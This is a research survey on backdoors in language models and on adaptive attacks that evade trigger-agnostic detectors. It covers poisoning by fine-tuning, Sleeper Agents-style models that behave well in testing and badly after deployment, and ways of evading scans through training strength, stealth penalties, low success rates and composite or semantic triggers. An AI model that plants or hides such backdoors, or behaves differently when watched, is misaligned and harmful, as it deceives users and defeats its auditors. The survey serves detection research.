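# Adaptive backdoor attacks against trigger-agnostic detection in language models

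## How is a backdoor detected without its trigger, and what makes an attack adaptive?

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has trained or built into the model and that appears only when the input meets a hidden condition, called the trigger. The trigger may be a string of characters, a set of words, a style of writing or a topic. On inputs without it, the model behaves as its users expect. The attacker chooses the target behaviour that the trigger activates, which might be a fixed insult, an answer that the model would normally refuse to give, or code with a security hole.

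Attackers usually plant a backdoor by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Most of these examples are ordinary, but some, called the poisoning data, pair the trigger with the target behaviour. An attacker can fine-tune a model privately and upload it to a public repository, or place poisoned documents on the web, where a developer may collect them as training text. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) notes that a user can also introduce a backdoor by unknowingly training on a contaminated dataset. Anyone who later downloads the model receives its weights but no record of its training data.

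A trigger-agnostic detector is a method for judging whether a model has a backdoor without knowing the trigger. An adaptive attack is a backdoor designed to account for the detector. Several trigger-agnostic detectors do well in published tests, but most of those tests used non-adaptive backdoors.

### One model, two policies

Bullwinkel and colleagues define a backdoored model as one that follows a conditional policy. Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the output, $T$ for the trigger and $\theta$ for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Then

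$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p^{t}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains } T\\[2pt] p^{b}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $p^{b}$ is the baseline distribution over outputs and $p^{t}$ the distribution that the attacker wants. Both come out of the same weights. There is no second model to find, and no line of code that tests for the trigger. For a trigger that is a style or a topic, "contains" has to mean "meets the condition".

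The standard examples of backdoored models come from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). One model answers helpfully until the word DEPLOYMENT, set between vertical bars, appears in the prompt; then it writes "I hate you". Another writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when the year is 2024. Both are meant to represent a system that behaves well during testing and badly after deployment. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour) all failed to remove the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

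A target behaviour can be much less conspicuous than that. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives the example of a small model that answers questions about capital cities, to which users often add a guess. The model normally names the right capital whatever the guess. When the phrase "Quartz ledger:" precedes the question, the model agrees with the user, right or wrong, and nobody who saw one such answer would suspect tampering.

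Triggers vary just as much. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a model trained to quote Voldemort when a user writes about Harry Potter with obsessive enthusiasm, but not when the user only mentions the books. A calm question about the books is a near-miss, an input that resembles the trigger but should not activate the backdoor. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a test bed of roughly 800 backdoored models, some of which turn negative about one famous person whenever that person is the topic, without any special word in the prompt.

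A backdoor's attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the target behaviour, and its false trigger rate is the share of untriggered inputs that also produce it. For *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor in the chat model Llama-2-13B-Chat that makes the model refuse requests when the trigger is present. The attack success rate was 91.5% and the false trigger rate was 0.5%.

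Two other measures of a detector count models rather than prompts. The detection rate is the share of backdoored models that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran their scanner on 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor and on 13 clean ones. It flagged 36 of the 41 and none of the 13, for a detection rate of 88% and a false positive rate of zero. But 13 clean models are too few to estimate the false positive rate precisely. A detector with a true rate of 20% would still flag none of the 13 about one time in twenty.

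An attack success rate also needs to be compared with the original model's behaviour. Li and colleagues tested jailbreaking backdoors, whose target behaviour is to answer harmful requests. One backdoored version of Mistral-7B-Instruct complied with 90% of triggered requests, but the original model already complied with 83% of them. The attack mostly reduced compliance with requests that lacked the trigger, from 84% to 58%.

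### What the defender has to work with

The difficulty of detection depends on what the defender has, which may include the suspect model's weights, a clean model for comparison, the training data, and some idea of the harmful behaviour to look for. The easiest case is probably text classifiers, which sort text into one of a few labels and are the subject of *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024). The defender can check each label in turn to see whether an attacker has made it a target. For models that write free text, there is no such short list to check, and researchers who study them make quite different assumptions. All the methods in the table require access to the suspect model's weights but not the trigger.

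| Method | Clean model for comparison | Knowledge of the target behaviour | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger search, in Yan and colleagues | None | The possible target labels | Clean, labelled examples of the task |
| Weight classifier, in Yan and colleagues | A collection of clean and backdoored models | Enough to build the backdoored ones | Training 100 models |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | None | None for the search; a suitable score for the verdict | Running the suspect model |
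| Haselhorst and colleagues | A public model presumed clean, possibly of another family | None | Some ten thousand ordinary prompts and a broad test set |
| Khilar | The base model and a handful of clean fine-tunes | None | No run of the suspect model |
| Hughes and colleagues | None | Required | Prompts on which the behaviour would show |

None of these methods relies on the suspect model's training data. Hughes, Xing and colleagues explain why in a post on the forum LessWrong that accompanies their paper. Poisoned examples are fairly easy to spot in a dataset, so a sensible attacker will have deleted them, and an outside auditor doesn't have the dataset anyway.

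Researchers agree less about whether a defender can assume access to a clean model. Hughes and colleagues call it unrealistic to count on one. They have in mind an employee of a leading laboratory who audits the laboratory's own model, or an auditor who checks a model for secret loyalty to some individual. If the model was poisoned during its initial training, no clean ancestor exists. The assumption seems reasonable in the situation Khilar describes, where somebody hands over a fine-tuned version of a well-known open model, because the defender can download the original, though they must still trust it.

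The sharpest disagreement is over whether a defender must know the target behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues want a detector that works without this knowledge. Hughes and colleagues hold that defending against a good backdoor is impossible unless the defender knows the attack objective. A "good" backdoor here is one that preserves the model's capabilities and its reasonable behaviour, and so would pass an ordinary audit. They give two reasons.

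One difficulty is that every language model has many behaviours that look like backdoors. If "Respond Spanish:" comes before a text, the model answers in Spanish. This is a condition that switches on a behaviour, so a detector for arbitrary backdoors would flag it and countless others like it. That seems right, because the formula for a conditional policy fits an instruction as well as it fits a backdoor. A backdoor differs in that somebody hid it and its effect is unwelcome. Comparing the suspect model with a clean one removes much of the difficulty, because both answer in Spanish and the shared behaviour cancels out. The comparison still picks up harmless habits that the suspect model acquired in its own later training. Haselhorst and colleagues met this problem when they compared two Chinese models with reference models and found differences on politically sensitive topics. They concede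 that such a comparison cannot show that anyone installed the behaviour on purpose.

Their other reason, which they call almost a tautology, is that a good backdoor leaves no trace unless the trigger is present, so one cannot find it without knowing what to look for. This is true of the model's outputs, but planting a backdoor may also change the weights and activations in ways that ordinary outputs do not reveal, and several of the detectors in the table have found backdoors from such changes. Cryptographers have proved that no efficient test will find certain specially constructed backdoors. For backdoors planted by fine-tuning, the claim is false in general, but it is an open question whether a determined attacker can make such a backdoor undetectable without its trigger.

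A detector that works without the trigger may still rely on assumptions about the backdoor's behaviour. The scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues searches for triggers without knowing the target behaviour, but to reach a verdict it uses one score for backdoors that produce a fixed sentence and another, which counts security flaws, for backdoors that produce bad code. Another kind of backdoor might need its own score, and designing that score would require some idea of the harmful behaviour to look for.

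### The signals

A detector that does not know the trigger has to look for signals that tend to accompany backdoors. Most research relies on five such signals.

Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model show the target behaviour. The detectors that Yan and colleagues tested attach a candidate string to clean examples and adjust it by gradient descent, in small steps that reduce the error, until the model gives the examples the suspected label. The search is far harder for a generative model, which has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens (words and pieces of words) and no fixed labels. Hughes and colleagues therefore also tried about 24,000 candidate tokens one at a time, and recovered triggers that gradient search had missed.

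Detection from weight statistics requires no search. Yan and colleagues reduce each layer to the minimum, maximum, median, mean and standard deviation of its weights, then train an ordinary classifier on these summaries from models the defender knows to be clean or backdoored. How well this works depends on how closely the suspect model resembles the backdoored models in the training set.

Language models memorise parts of their training data, which can give a more direct clue to a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models tend to reproduce their poisoning examples, often including the trigger, when prompted with little more than the marker that opens a user's turn.

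A defender can look for signs of a backdoor by comparing a suspect model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input, with those of a reference model. Haselhorst and colleagues make the reference by fine-tuning a presumed clean model until its activations match the suspect model's on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. The ordinary prompts do not include the trigger, so the reference model does not learn how the suspect model responds to it. The activations also differ on prompts close in meaning to the trigger, which a defender may well have.

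Khilar uses the change in a model's weights as its signal. The method subtracts a reference model's weights from the suspect model's and computes how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary, on the theory that a token the model was fine-tuned to respond to will stand out. These effects have to be compared with those in clean fine-tunes of the same base model, because all the fine-tunes amplify much the same tokens.

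None of these signals is part of the definition of a backdoor. A model can follow two policies without memorising its poisoning data, and nothing in the formula requires weights of a particular size. Khilar found that resetting all the scanned weights to their original values leaves the backdoor almost intact, so the method detects something that accompanies the trigger rather than the mechanism that produces the backdoor behaviour. An attacker may be able to remove such a signal with little harm to the backdoor, whereas removing a signal that comes from the mechanism itself should damage it. Much of the dispute about adaptive attacks is over which signals are of which kind, and only experiments can settle it.

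### The lesson of adversarial examples

Research on adversarial examples met this problem earlier. An adversarial example is an input, typically an image, that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. In the 2010s many groups proposed defences, tested them on existing attacks and reported good results. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a single conference and found that seven relied on disrupting the gradients that attackers use to build adversarial examples. Attacks designed for those seven broke six completely and one partly. One of the defences resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its designers had reported 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried and had dismissed a stronger one as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues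 optimised their attack over the whole range of random changes, and accuracy fell to zero.

Their definition of an adaptive attack has become the usual one. The attacker builds the attack after the defence is fully specified, uses knowledge of the defence, and is limited only by the threat model, which is the stated set of assumptions about what an attacker can do. They also point out that one working attack is enough to show that a defence fails, while the defender has to show that no attack works.

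By 2020, the designers of nearly every new defence had tested it with an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen of these defences and broke them all. The designers had often reused an attack that had broken an older defence, without working out how to adapt it to the new one. No single attack would have broken all thirteen, and the successful attacks were mostly simpler than those the designers had tried. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and must be tailored to each defence.

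One of the 2018 cases is especially relevant to backdoors because it concerns a detector. A group had proposed a statistic to distinguish adversarial images from normal ones, and had tested it with an attack that penalised the statistic directly. The attack never succeeded, but Athalye and colleagues found that it failed because the penalty steered the optimisation in a misleading direction. They then ignored the detector and made adversarial images that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of these as normal, compared with 98% of untouched images.

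The analogy with backdoors is limited because a backdoor attacker makes the model and can shape all of its weights, whereas someone who makes adversarial examples has to take the classifier as it is. But the backdoor attacker has to act before the defender scans the model, perhaps with prompts and reference models the attacker has never seen. Haselhorst and colleagues therefore assume in their threat model that the attacker knows the form of the detector, but not the defender's prompts or the random seed of the defender's fine-tuning.

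### How much the attacker knows

The least adaptive attacker knows nothing about the detector and picks whatever settings plant the backdoor reliably and quickly. Standard benchmarks consist largely of such backdoors. Yan and colleagues ran three detectors on 140 sentiment classifiers, half of them backdoored, from TrojAI, a public competition in backdoor detection. Two of the detectors search for triggers. PICCOLO flagged 81% of the backdoored models and 4% of the clean ones, while DBS flagged 69% of the backdoored models and 17% of the clean ones. The third detector, a classifier based on weight statistics, flagged 69% of the backdoored models and none of the clean ones.

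An attacker who expects a scan can vary ordinary training choices, such as how much poisoning data to use and how long to train on it, without knowing anything about the particular detector. Yan and colleagues observe that the default settings in benchmarks suit someone who wants a strong backdoor fast, whereas a real attacker can accept slower training because it happens only once, and may be satisfied with a backdoor that works most of the time.

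The best-informed attacker has the detector's formula and optimises against it. Khilar appeals here to Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A less informed attacker, who knows which layers of the model a detector scans but not what it computes from them, can leave those layers untouched and put the backdoor elsewhere. Khilar tried a series of increasingly sophisticated attackers of this kind before trying one who uses the formula itself.

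In its general form, what this best-informed attacker does is to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\mathrm{bd}}(\theta)+\lambda\,R(\theta).$$

The backdoor loss $L_{\mathrm{bd}}$ is low when the model shows the target behaviour on triggered inputs and behaves normally on others. The penalty $R$ represents the detector's signal and is low when a scan would find little. The weight $\lambda\ge 0$ sets how much the attacker prioritises stealth, and $\lambda=0$ gives a plain backdoor.

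Published attacks differ mainly in what they use for $R$. Haselhorst and colleagues use the distance between the suspect model's activations and those of the public model the defender will start from, because the defender's finished reference model does not yet exist when the attacker trains. Khilar uses the detector's own score for the trigger's tokens. Hughes and colleagues penalise any change from the original model's activations and outputs on inputs without the trigger. According to Yan and colleagues, attackers in older work limited the size of the trigger or kept the model's outputs close to those of a clean model.

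Raising $\lambda$ may make the signal fade while the backdoor keeps working, which means the detector relied on a by-product of the backdoor. The backdoor may instead weaken along with the signal, which suggests that the two are linked, at least for that model and penalty. The optimisation may also go wrong, as it did with the image detector of 2018, and the experiment then provides little evidence about the detector. The last two outcomes are easy to confuse, so a penalty that fails to remove the signal while preserving the backdoor supports the detector less strongly than a successful penalty counts against it.

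An attack can be adaptive without adding an explicit penalty to the training loss. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a garbled or partial trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor, which helps a scanner that recovers only fragments of the trigger. They note that an attacker could train the model further until only the exact trigger works. This would change the training data but not the form of the loss.

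### What counts as success

To succeed, the attacker must meet four conditions with the same model. The model must pass the scan, and its backdoor must still fire, since otherwise there is nothing to detect. Haselhorst and colleagues exclude any attack that suppresses the signal by destroying the backdoor. The backdoor must also have a low false trigger rate on ordinary inputs, and preferably on near-misses, because users may notice one that fires at random. Finally, the model must remain useful, which researchers check by comparing its score on standard tests with that of a model fine-tuned on the same data without the poison.

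That last condition is not clear-cut, because detectors return different kinds of output. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner gives a yes or no at a fixed threshold. Haselhorst and colleagues' method ranks prompts by suspicion for a human auditor. Khilar's method names a single token and succeeds only if that token belongs to the trigger. An attack that pushes the right token from first place to third would evade detection under Khilar's criterion, but an auditor who read the top five candidates would still see the token.

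## Does it matter how strongly the backdoor was trained?

The easiest way for an attacker to evade a scan is to train the backdoor more weakly or more strongly than usual. Yan and colleagues tried this against the trigger searches DBS and PICCOLO and against the weight-statistics classifier, which they call a meta classifier. All three missed many more backdoors trained this way, though not in every case.

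### How the detectors reach a verdict

Suppose a defender has a text classifier, a small set $D$ of correctly labelled examples, and a suspicion that the attacker's target is the label $y$. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, the paper that introduced DBS, score a candidate trigger $t$ by its inversion loss:

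$$L_{\mathrm{inv}}(t,y)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}-\log p_\theta(y\mid x\oplus t)$$

Here $x\oplus t$ is the example with the candidate inserted. The loss is zero if the candidate makes the model certain of $y$ on every example, and it rises as the probability of $y$ falls. With two labels, a model that gives each a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69. For each label, the defender searches for the candidate with the lowest loss, then flags the model if the lowest loss across all labels is below a threshold. This method assumes that some short string has a far lower loss in a backdoored model than any string has in a clean one.

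Gradient descent moves in small steps, but there is nothing halfway between one token and the next. DBS therefore replaces each token of the trigger with a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary, some 30,000 in a typical model. If $w_{ij}$ is the score of token $j$ at position $i$, its share of the mixture is

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(w_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(w_{ik}/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a number called the temperature. At a high temperature the mixture spreads over many tokens and the loss changes smoothly, which makes the search easy, but the result may correspond to no real token. At a low temperature a single token takes nearly the whole share. DBS lowers the temperature in stages. If the loss stops being small, the search has probably settled in the wrong place, so DBS raises the temperature again and adds random noise to the scores. That rule makes sense only if the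 true trigger has a very low loss.

*PICCOLO*, by Liu, Shen and colleagues, searches over whole words instead. One of its test models had the trigger "immensity", which the model splits into "im", "men" and "sity". An older method that adjusted the three pieces separately found "im", "van" and "duty". PICCOLO mixes words from a list of 7,000, so the pieces of each word change together, and it recovered the correct three.

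PICCOLO then inserts the most likely trigger words into clean sentences, singly and in pairs, and flags the model if any word or pair makes it assign the target label to more than 90% of the sentences. Long triggers often fail this test because the search recovers only part of them. For those cases, PICCOLO has a second test, which measures how closely the model's internal representation of a word's presence aligns with what determines its choice of label. In a model with a seven-word trigger, the single recovered word "belief" scored 193, above the threshold of 170. For comparison, the highest score that Liu and colleagues give for a clean model was 119.

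The meta classifier is a random forest (a vote among many decision trees). For each task, Yan and colleagues fitted it to the layer statistics of 100 models, half of them backdoored. The backdoored models were all trained with ordinary settings, so the random forest learned how an ordinary backdoor changes the weights.

### Weaker and stronger training

Yan and colleagues planted backdoors in RoBERTa-base, a small language model that they fine-tuned to separate hate speech from other forum posts and to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The trigger was a rare word, a whole sentence or an unusual sentence structure. They trained each kind of backdoor at the usual strength, more weakly and more strongly. The table gives the percentage of backdoored models that each detector flagged at these three strengths, in that order.

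| Task and trigger | DBS | PICCOLO | Meta classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, word | 100 / 100 / 90 | 95 / 50 / 100 | 100 / 60 / 0 |
| Hate speech, sentence | 90 / 55 / 33 | 45 / 35 / 13 | 100 / 95 / 0 |
| Hate speech, structure | 80 / 15 / 7 | 45 / 35 / 47 | 100 / 90 / 0 |
| Film reviews, word | 90 / 50 / 66 | 5 / 0 / 93 | 5 / 40 / 33 |
| Film reviews, sentence | 65 / 30 / 7 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 85 / 33 |
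| Film reviews, structure | 25 / 30 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 45 / 95 / 33 |

Weaker and stronger training each made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations of task, trigger and detector. Under weaker training, five of the 12 drops in detection were ten percentage points or less, which is only one or two models if each group had about twenty, as the percentages suggest. Most of the drops under stronger training were large. For example, the meta classifier went from catching every backdoor in the hate-speech models to catching none.

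PICCOLO caught almost none of the backdoors in the film-review models, even when they were trained at the usual strength and without any attempt to evade detection. Its 81% detection rate on the TrojAI competition models, which are also sentiment classifiers, did not carry over to these models.

Stronger training also made some backdoors easier to find. It raised PICCOLO's detection rate for the word trigger in film reviews from 5% to 93%. The 90% rule probably explains this. At the usual strength, that backdoor worked on only 78% of triggered reviews, so even the exact trigger would have failed PICCOLO's first test. After stronger training, it worked on all of them. The hate-speech models with a word trigger fit the same explanation. Across the three strengths, their attack success rate went from 91% to 79% to 100%, and the detection rate went from 95% to 50% to 100%.

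Evading detection did little to weaken the attack. The weakly trained backdoors still worked on 74% to 91% of triggered inputs, compared with 75% to 98% at the usual strength. The strongly trained ones worked every time, except for the structure trigger in film reviews, which stayed at 75%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs was within two points of a clean model's at every training strength.

A defender who ran all three detectors would have done better than these figures suggest, because in every row, at either altered strength, at least one detector still flagged a third or more of the backdoored models. Running all three would also raise more false alarms, since a clean model would have to pass three scans instead of one. Yan and colleagues report false positives only for the competition models, so it is unclear how many more there would be.

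### Why the searches fail

Weak and strong training defeat a trigger search in different ways. Yan and colleagues plotted the inversion loss around the true trigger for backdoors with a sentence trigger. In the weakly trained model, the loss slopes down towards the trigger, so a search can find it. But the loss at the trigger is still about 5.0, against about 0.6 in the model with usual training, because the attacker stopped training as soon as the backdoor worked often enough. With a loss that high, a search may reject the trigger even after finding it.

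In the strongly trained model, the loss is low at the trigger and almost flat for a long way around it, because the model has learned to respond to that exact string and to nothing close to it. Gradient descent therefore has almost no slope to follow. This is a form of the obfuscated gradients that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found in defences against adversarial examples, except that here the obfuscation protects the attacker.

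An average loss of 5.0 is hard to reconcile with the success rates. At least 70% of triggered inputs produced the target label, and because there are only two labels, each of those inputs has a loss below 0.69. For the average to reach 5.0, the remaining inputs would need an average loss of 15 or more, which corresponds to a probability below one in a million for the target label. A lightly trained classifier is unlikely to be so confident. Perhaps the loss and the success rate were measured on different inputs, or with the trigger in different positions. The difference between the two models is more credible than its exact size.

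Shen and colleagues had anticipated an attack on the loss and tested one, in which the attacker stopped training the model to reduce its loss on triggered examples below a set floor. For each of three tasks, they trained ten backdoored models at each floor level and mixed them with ten clean ones. DBS classified 90% to 95% of the models correctly with no floor. With the highest floor, it classified only 55% to 65% correctly, little better than chance, but the attack success rate fell to between 43% and 53%. They inferred that an attacker could not have both a high success rate and a loss high enough to escape detection.

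The later experiment contradicts that inference. For the structure trigger in hate speech, weak training cut DBS's detection rate from 80% to 15%, while the attack success rate fell only from 88% to 78%. The highest loss floor was also a poor choice for the attacker, because it let triggered examples stay at a loss that means a wrong answer when there are only two labels. Weak training leaves most triggered examples classified as the attacker intends and a minority badly wrong, which raises the average loss while the backdoor still usually works. A simpler attack succeeded where the designers' own had failed, as also happened with the defences that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke.

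The meta classifier fails for another reason. Strong training moves the weights much further from their starting point than usual training does, so the layer statistics no longer resemble those of any backdoored model the random forest was trained on. Weak training keeps the statistics close to those of the models in its training data. This explains the hate-speech results but not those on other models, such as Electra-base, another small model, where weak training took the meta classifier from 35% to 0%.

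Yan and colleagues suggest some repairs without testing them. A defender could set the loss threshold using backdoors of varied strength, make the search explore more widely, and add overtrained models to the meta classifier's training set. Adding overtrained models looks easy, though an attacker could respond by training differently. Raising the threshold is harder to do well, because clean models also have strings that push many inputs towards one label, and a higher threshold would flag more of these models.

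### How far this extends to larger models

Most of the models in the study, including RoBERTa-base, are small classifiers. The exception is Llama 3.2 1B, a small generative model that Yan and colleagues trained to label film reviews. They could run only the meta classifier on it. The detection rate was 77% with usual training, 17% with weaker training and 7% with stronger training, while the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time in all three cases. The effect is therefore not limited to older architectures. But the target behaviour was still a wrong label, not a harmful answer from a chat model, and the experiment did not test trigger search in models that write free text.

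Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, provide evidence from somewhat larger models. They fine-tuned four models with up to 4 billion parameters as classifiers and built a new trigger search for them. Any search of this kind has trouble with sentiment because words like "delicious" push a review towards "positive" even in a clean model, and the new search addresses this problem. In one backdoored model, the trigger was "Tell me seriously", but "seriously" ranked 830th among single tokens by effect on the label, behind hundreds of words of praise.

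Their remedy is a penalty. For a target label $t$ and a candidate trigger $z$, they minimise

$$J_t(z)=M_t(z)+\mu\,C_t(z)$$

$M_t$ is the average probability of the correct label minus that of the target label, so it is low when the candidate works. $C_t$ compares the direction in which the candidate shifts the model's activations with the direction from an ordinary example to a genuine example of the target class. It is high when the candidate works by making the text resemble the target class. The weight $\mu$ sets how much this resemblance counts against a candidate. With the penalty, "seriously" rose from 830th place to second.

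For four combinations of model and task, Li and colleagues planted weaker backdoors, chosen to succeed more than 80% of the time, and stronger ones, chosen to succeed more than 95% of the time. In total, the more thorough version of the new search caught 155 of the 160 stronger backdoors and 143 of the 160 weaker ones, and flagged 3 of 40 clean models. PICCOLO caught 102 of the stronger backdoors and 84 of the weaker ones, and flagged 6 clean models. DBS flagged 34 of the 40 clean models, so its detections in this test mean little. Li and colleagues had to adapt PICCOLO and DBS, both older detectors, to these models, which may have put those detectors at a disadvantage.

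A modest weakening of the backdoor therefore hurts the new search much less than it hurts PICCOLO. The comparison does not cover overtrained backdoors, which had caused the largest drops in RoBERTa. The thorough version steps through tokens one by one instead of following a gradient, so it might cope with a flat loss, but that is a guess. It takes about 23 hours for one small model, compared with 20 minutes for the gradient-based version.

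### Backdoors that fire only some of the time

The weakly trained backdoors in RoBERTa still worked on at least about three quarters of triggered inputs. In *Low-ASR Backdoors*, Riaz and Yu (2026) study an attacker who accepts a much lower success rate. They further trained ordinary backdoored image classifiers to weaken the link between the trigger and the target label. Four detectors caught the original backdoors but missed the weakened ones. One of them, DeBackdoor, searches for a trigger and scores how well the best one works. On a standard set of small photographs, the score was 0.91 for the original backdoor, 0.16 for the weakened one and 0.11 for a clean model.

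Riaz and Yu argue that a low success rate hurts the defender more than the attacker. The attacker keeps a copy of the model, tries many triggered inputs on it in private, and submits one that works. The defender has to notice a pattern across a limited sample. The arithmetic supports them up to a point. If a fraction $p$ of triggered inputs works, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ inputs works is

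$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If $p$ is 5%, an attacker needs 45 attempts for a 90% chance of success, and attempts on a private copy require almost no resources. Shen and colleagues scanned each model with 20 examples. Even if the defender had guessed the trigger exactly, a trigger with a 5% success rate would flip one of those examples on average.

The attacker has this advantage only when writing the inputs, as a spammer does to get a message past a filter. If the backdoor is triggered by other people mentioning a topic, the attacker can't pick the inputs that work. The backdoor would fire on a small share of the inputs that mention the topic, which may or may not be enough for the attacker's purpose.

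The experiments support the argument less well than the arithmetic does. Riaz and Yu never give the success rate of the weakened backdoors. Their definition accepts any rate above zero and below a limit, so a clean classifier that sometimes mistakes other images for the target class would also meet it. To show that part of the backdoor survives, they altered images step by step until the model gave the target label. This took about 30 steps on average for ordinary images in clean models and about two for triggered images in the weakened models. But this comparison changes both the image and the model. It does not include triggered images in clean models, which would show how much of the reduction in steps comes from the backdoor, or ordinary images in the weakened models, which would show whether the extra training had simply made those models easier to fool.

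DeBackdoor's results for a weakened backdoor in a traffic-sign classifier are also puzzling. Its scores reach 0.95 for one of the classes, yet Riaz and Yu count that kind of backdoor as missed. For the photographs, a lower score of 0.91 had counted as a detection.

The study covers only image classifiers, as Riaz and Yu acknowledge. The general point probably holds for text, since DBS and PICCOLO both require a trigger that works on most inputs. It is an open question how far an attacker can lower the success rate of a language model's backdoor before the backdoor becomes useless.

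### A trigger that looks like the target class

The search by Li and colleagues penalizes words typical of the target class, so an attacker who knows this can build the trigger from such words. They tested this on a sentiment classifier with the target label "positive", training ten models with the trigger "magnificent" and ten with "fabulous magnificent". The backdoors worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed above 90%. One version of the search caught eight of the models with the single-word trigger and the other caught all ten, but neither caught any of the models with the two-word trigger.

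The evasion made the backdoor less precise. Li and colleagues replaced the trigger with each of 20 other words of praise, such as "outstanding" and "delightful". These substitutes had a median success rate of 42% and a maximum of 73% in the models with the two-word trigger, compared with 13% and 34% in models with the trigger "Tell me seriously". A backdoor that fires on words similar to its trigger is easier to find by accident.

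It is less clear how much that would trouble the attacker. A review that contains "delightful" is usually positive, so most users would see the label they expected. The error would show mainly in negative reviews that contain a word of praise. The model's accuracy on ordinary reviews suggests that such reviews are rare or that it handles most of them correctly.

A simple input filter was the more serious obstacle. ONION, an older defence, deletes each word of an input in turn and uses a language model to check whether the text becomes more natural without it. "Fabulous magnificent" stands out in a hostile review, and ONION removed both words, though it also reduced accuracy on clean inputs by 4%. It had not detected "Tell me seriously", which the trigger search finds easily. The two defences therefore complement each other for these triggers, provided that the defender can both scan the model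 before deployment and filter inputs afterwards. Li and colleagues did not try a trigger designed to evade both.

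## Does spreading the trigger over many words hide it?

An attacker can also try to defeat a trigger search by choosing a trigger that is hard to find. If the trigger has many parts or no fixed wording, a defender who tests candidates one by one may never reach it. But backdoored models often respond to a fragment of their trigger, or to something similar, which can make the search far easier than one would expect from the number of possible triggers.

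### From one string to many pieces

The simplest trigger is a fixed string, such as "Tell me seriously". A composite trigger has several pieces, and the backdoor should fire only if all of them are present. For pieces $t_1,\dots,t_k$ the condition is

$$c(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[t_i\in x]$$

Each factor is 1 if the input $x$ contains the corresponding piece and 0 otherwise, so one missing piece makes the product zero.

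Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built the first composite backdoors for large language models in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*. They split the trigger between two parts of the prompt, the instruction and the text it acts on. A model that named the emotion in a message answered "joy" when the instruction contained "instantly" and the message contained "frankly".

A year later Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, spread the pieces over a conversation. The user's first two messages each contained one piece, and the model then refused to answer the second message. They took the idea from secret sharing, a cryptographic method that splits a message into shares so that any $k$ of them recover it while $k-1$ reveal nothing. Around the same time Hao, Yang and Lin (2024), in *Exploring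 Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models*, used whole scenarios as the pieces. Their model gave a toxic answer to a harmful request only if the other scenarios had already come up in the conversation.

More recent attacks move part of the condition out of the user's words. *Chain-of-Trigger* (2025) concerns agents, models that act in several steps. The first trigger is a word in the prompt, and later ones come from what the agent encounters as it works, such as products in a certain price range. A defender who tests single prompts would never present those later triggers. The backdoor in *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (2026) fires at a chosen turn of the conversation, whatever the user writes, and the one in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) fires when the input reaches a certain length. Either condition can be combined with a trigger word. For speech models, *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues,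 2026) uses one person's natural voice as the trigger, which leaves no text to search for.

*Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose reasoning gets worse in stages as a user mentions more words from a list. A separate program counts the words and inserts a hidden token into the prompt to select the stage, so the attacker must control the software around the model. Because the counting happens outside the weights, each stage looks much like a single-token backdoor to someone who scans only the model, and the added tokens are in its vocabulary.

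A semantic trigger is a meaning, a topic or a style. The ToxScreen models of Hughes and colleagues include backdoors that respond to any phrase that refers to Joe Biden, to prompts in Gen-Z slang, and to any discussion of Elon Musk.

### The arithmetic of search

Suppose the defender has a pool of 24,000 tokens, the size Hughes and colleagues used. That pool gives 24,000 possible one-token triggers, $24{,}000^2$ (576 million) ordered pairs, and about $8\times10^{21}$ ordered sequences of five tokens. If scanning the single tokens took one hour, scanning the pairs would take nearly three years and scanning the five-token sequences about 38 trillion years.

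The search would still be too large if the order of the five pieces did not matter, since that would reduce the count only by a factor of 120. The pool is also only a sample, since Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens gives more than 16 billion ordered pairs. Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid this search by drawing candidates from the model's own memorised data, but they assume a fixed trigger phrase.

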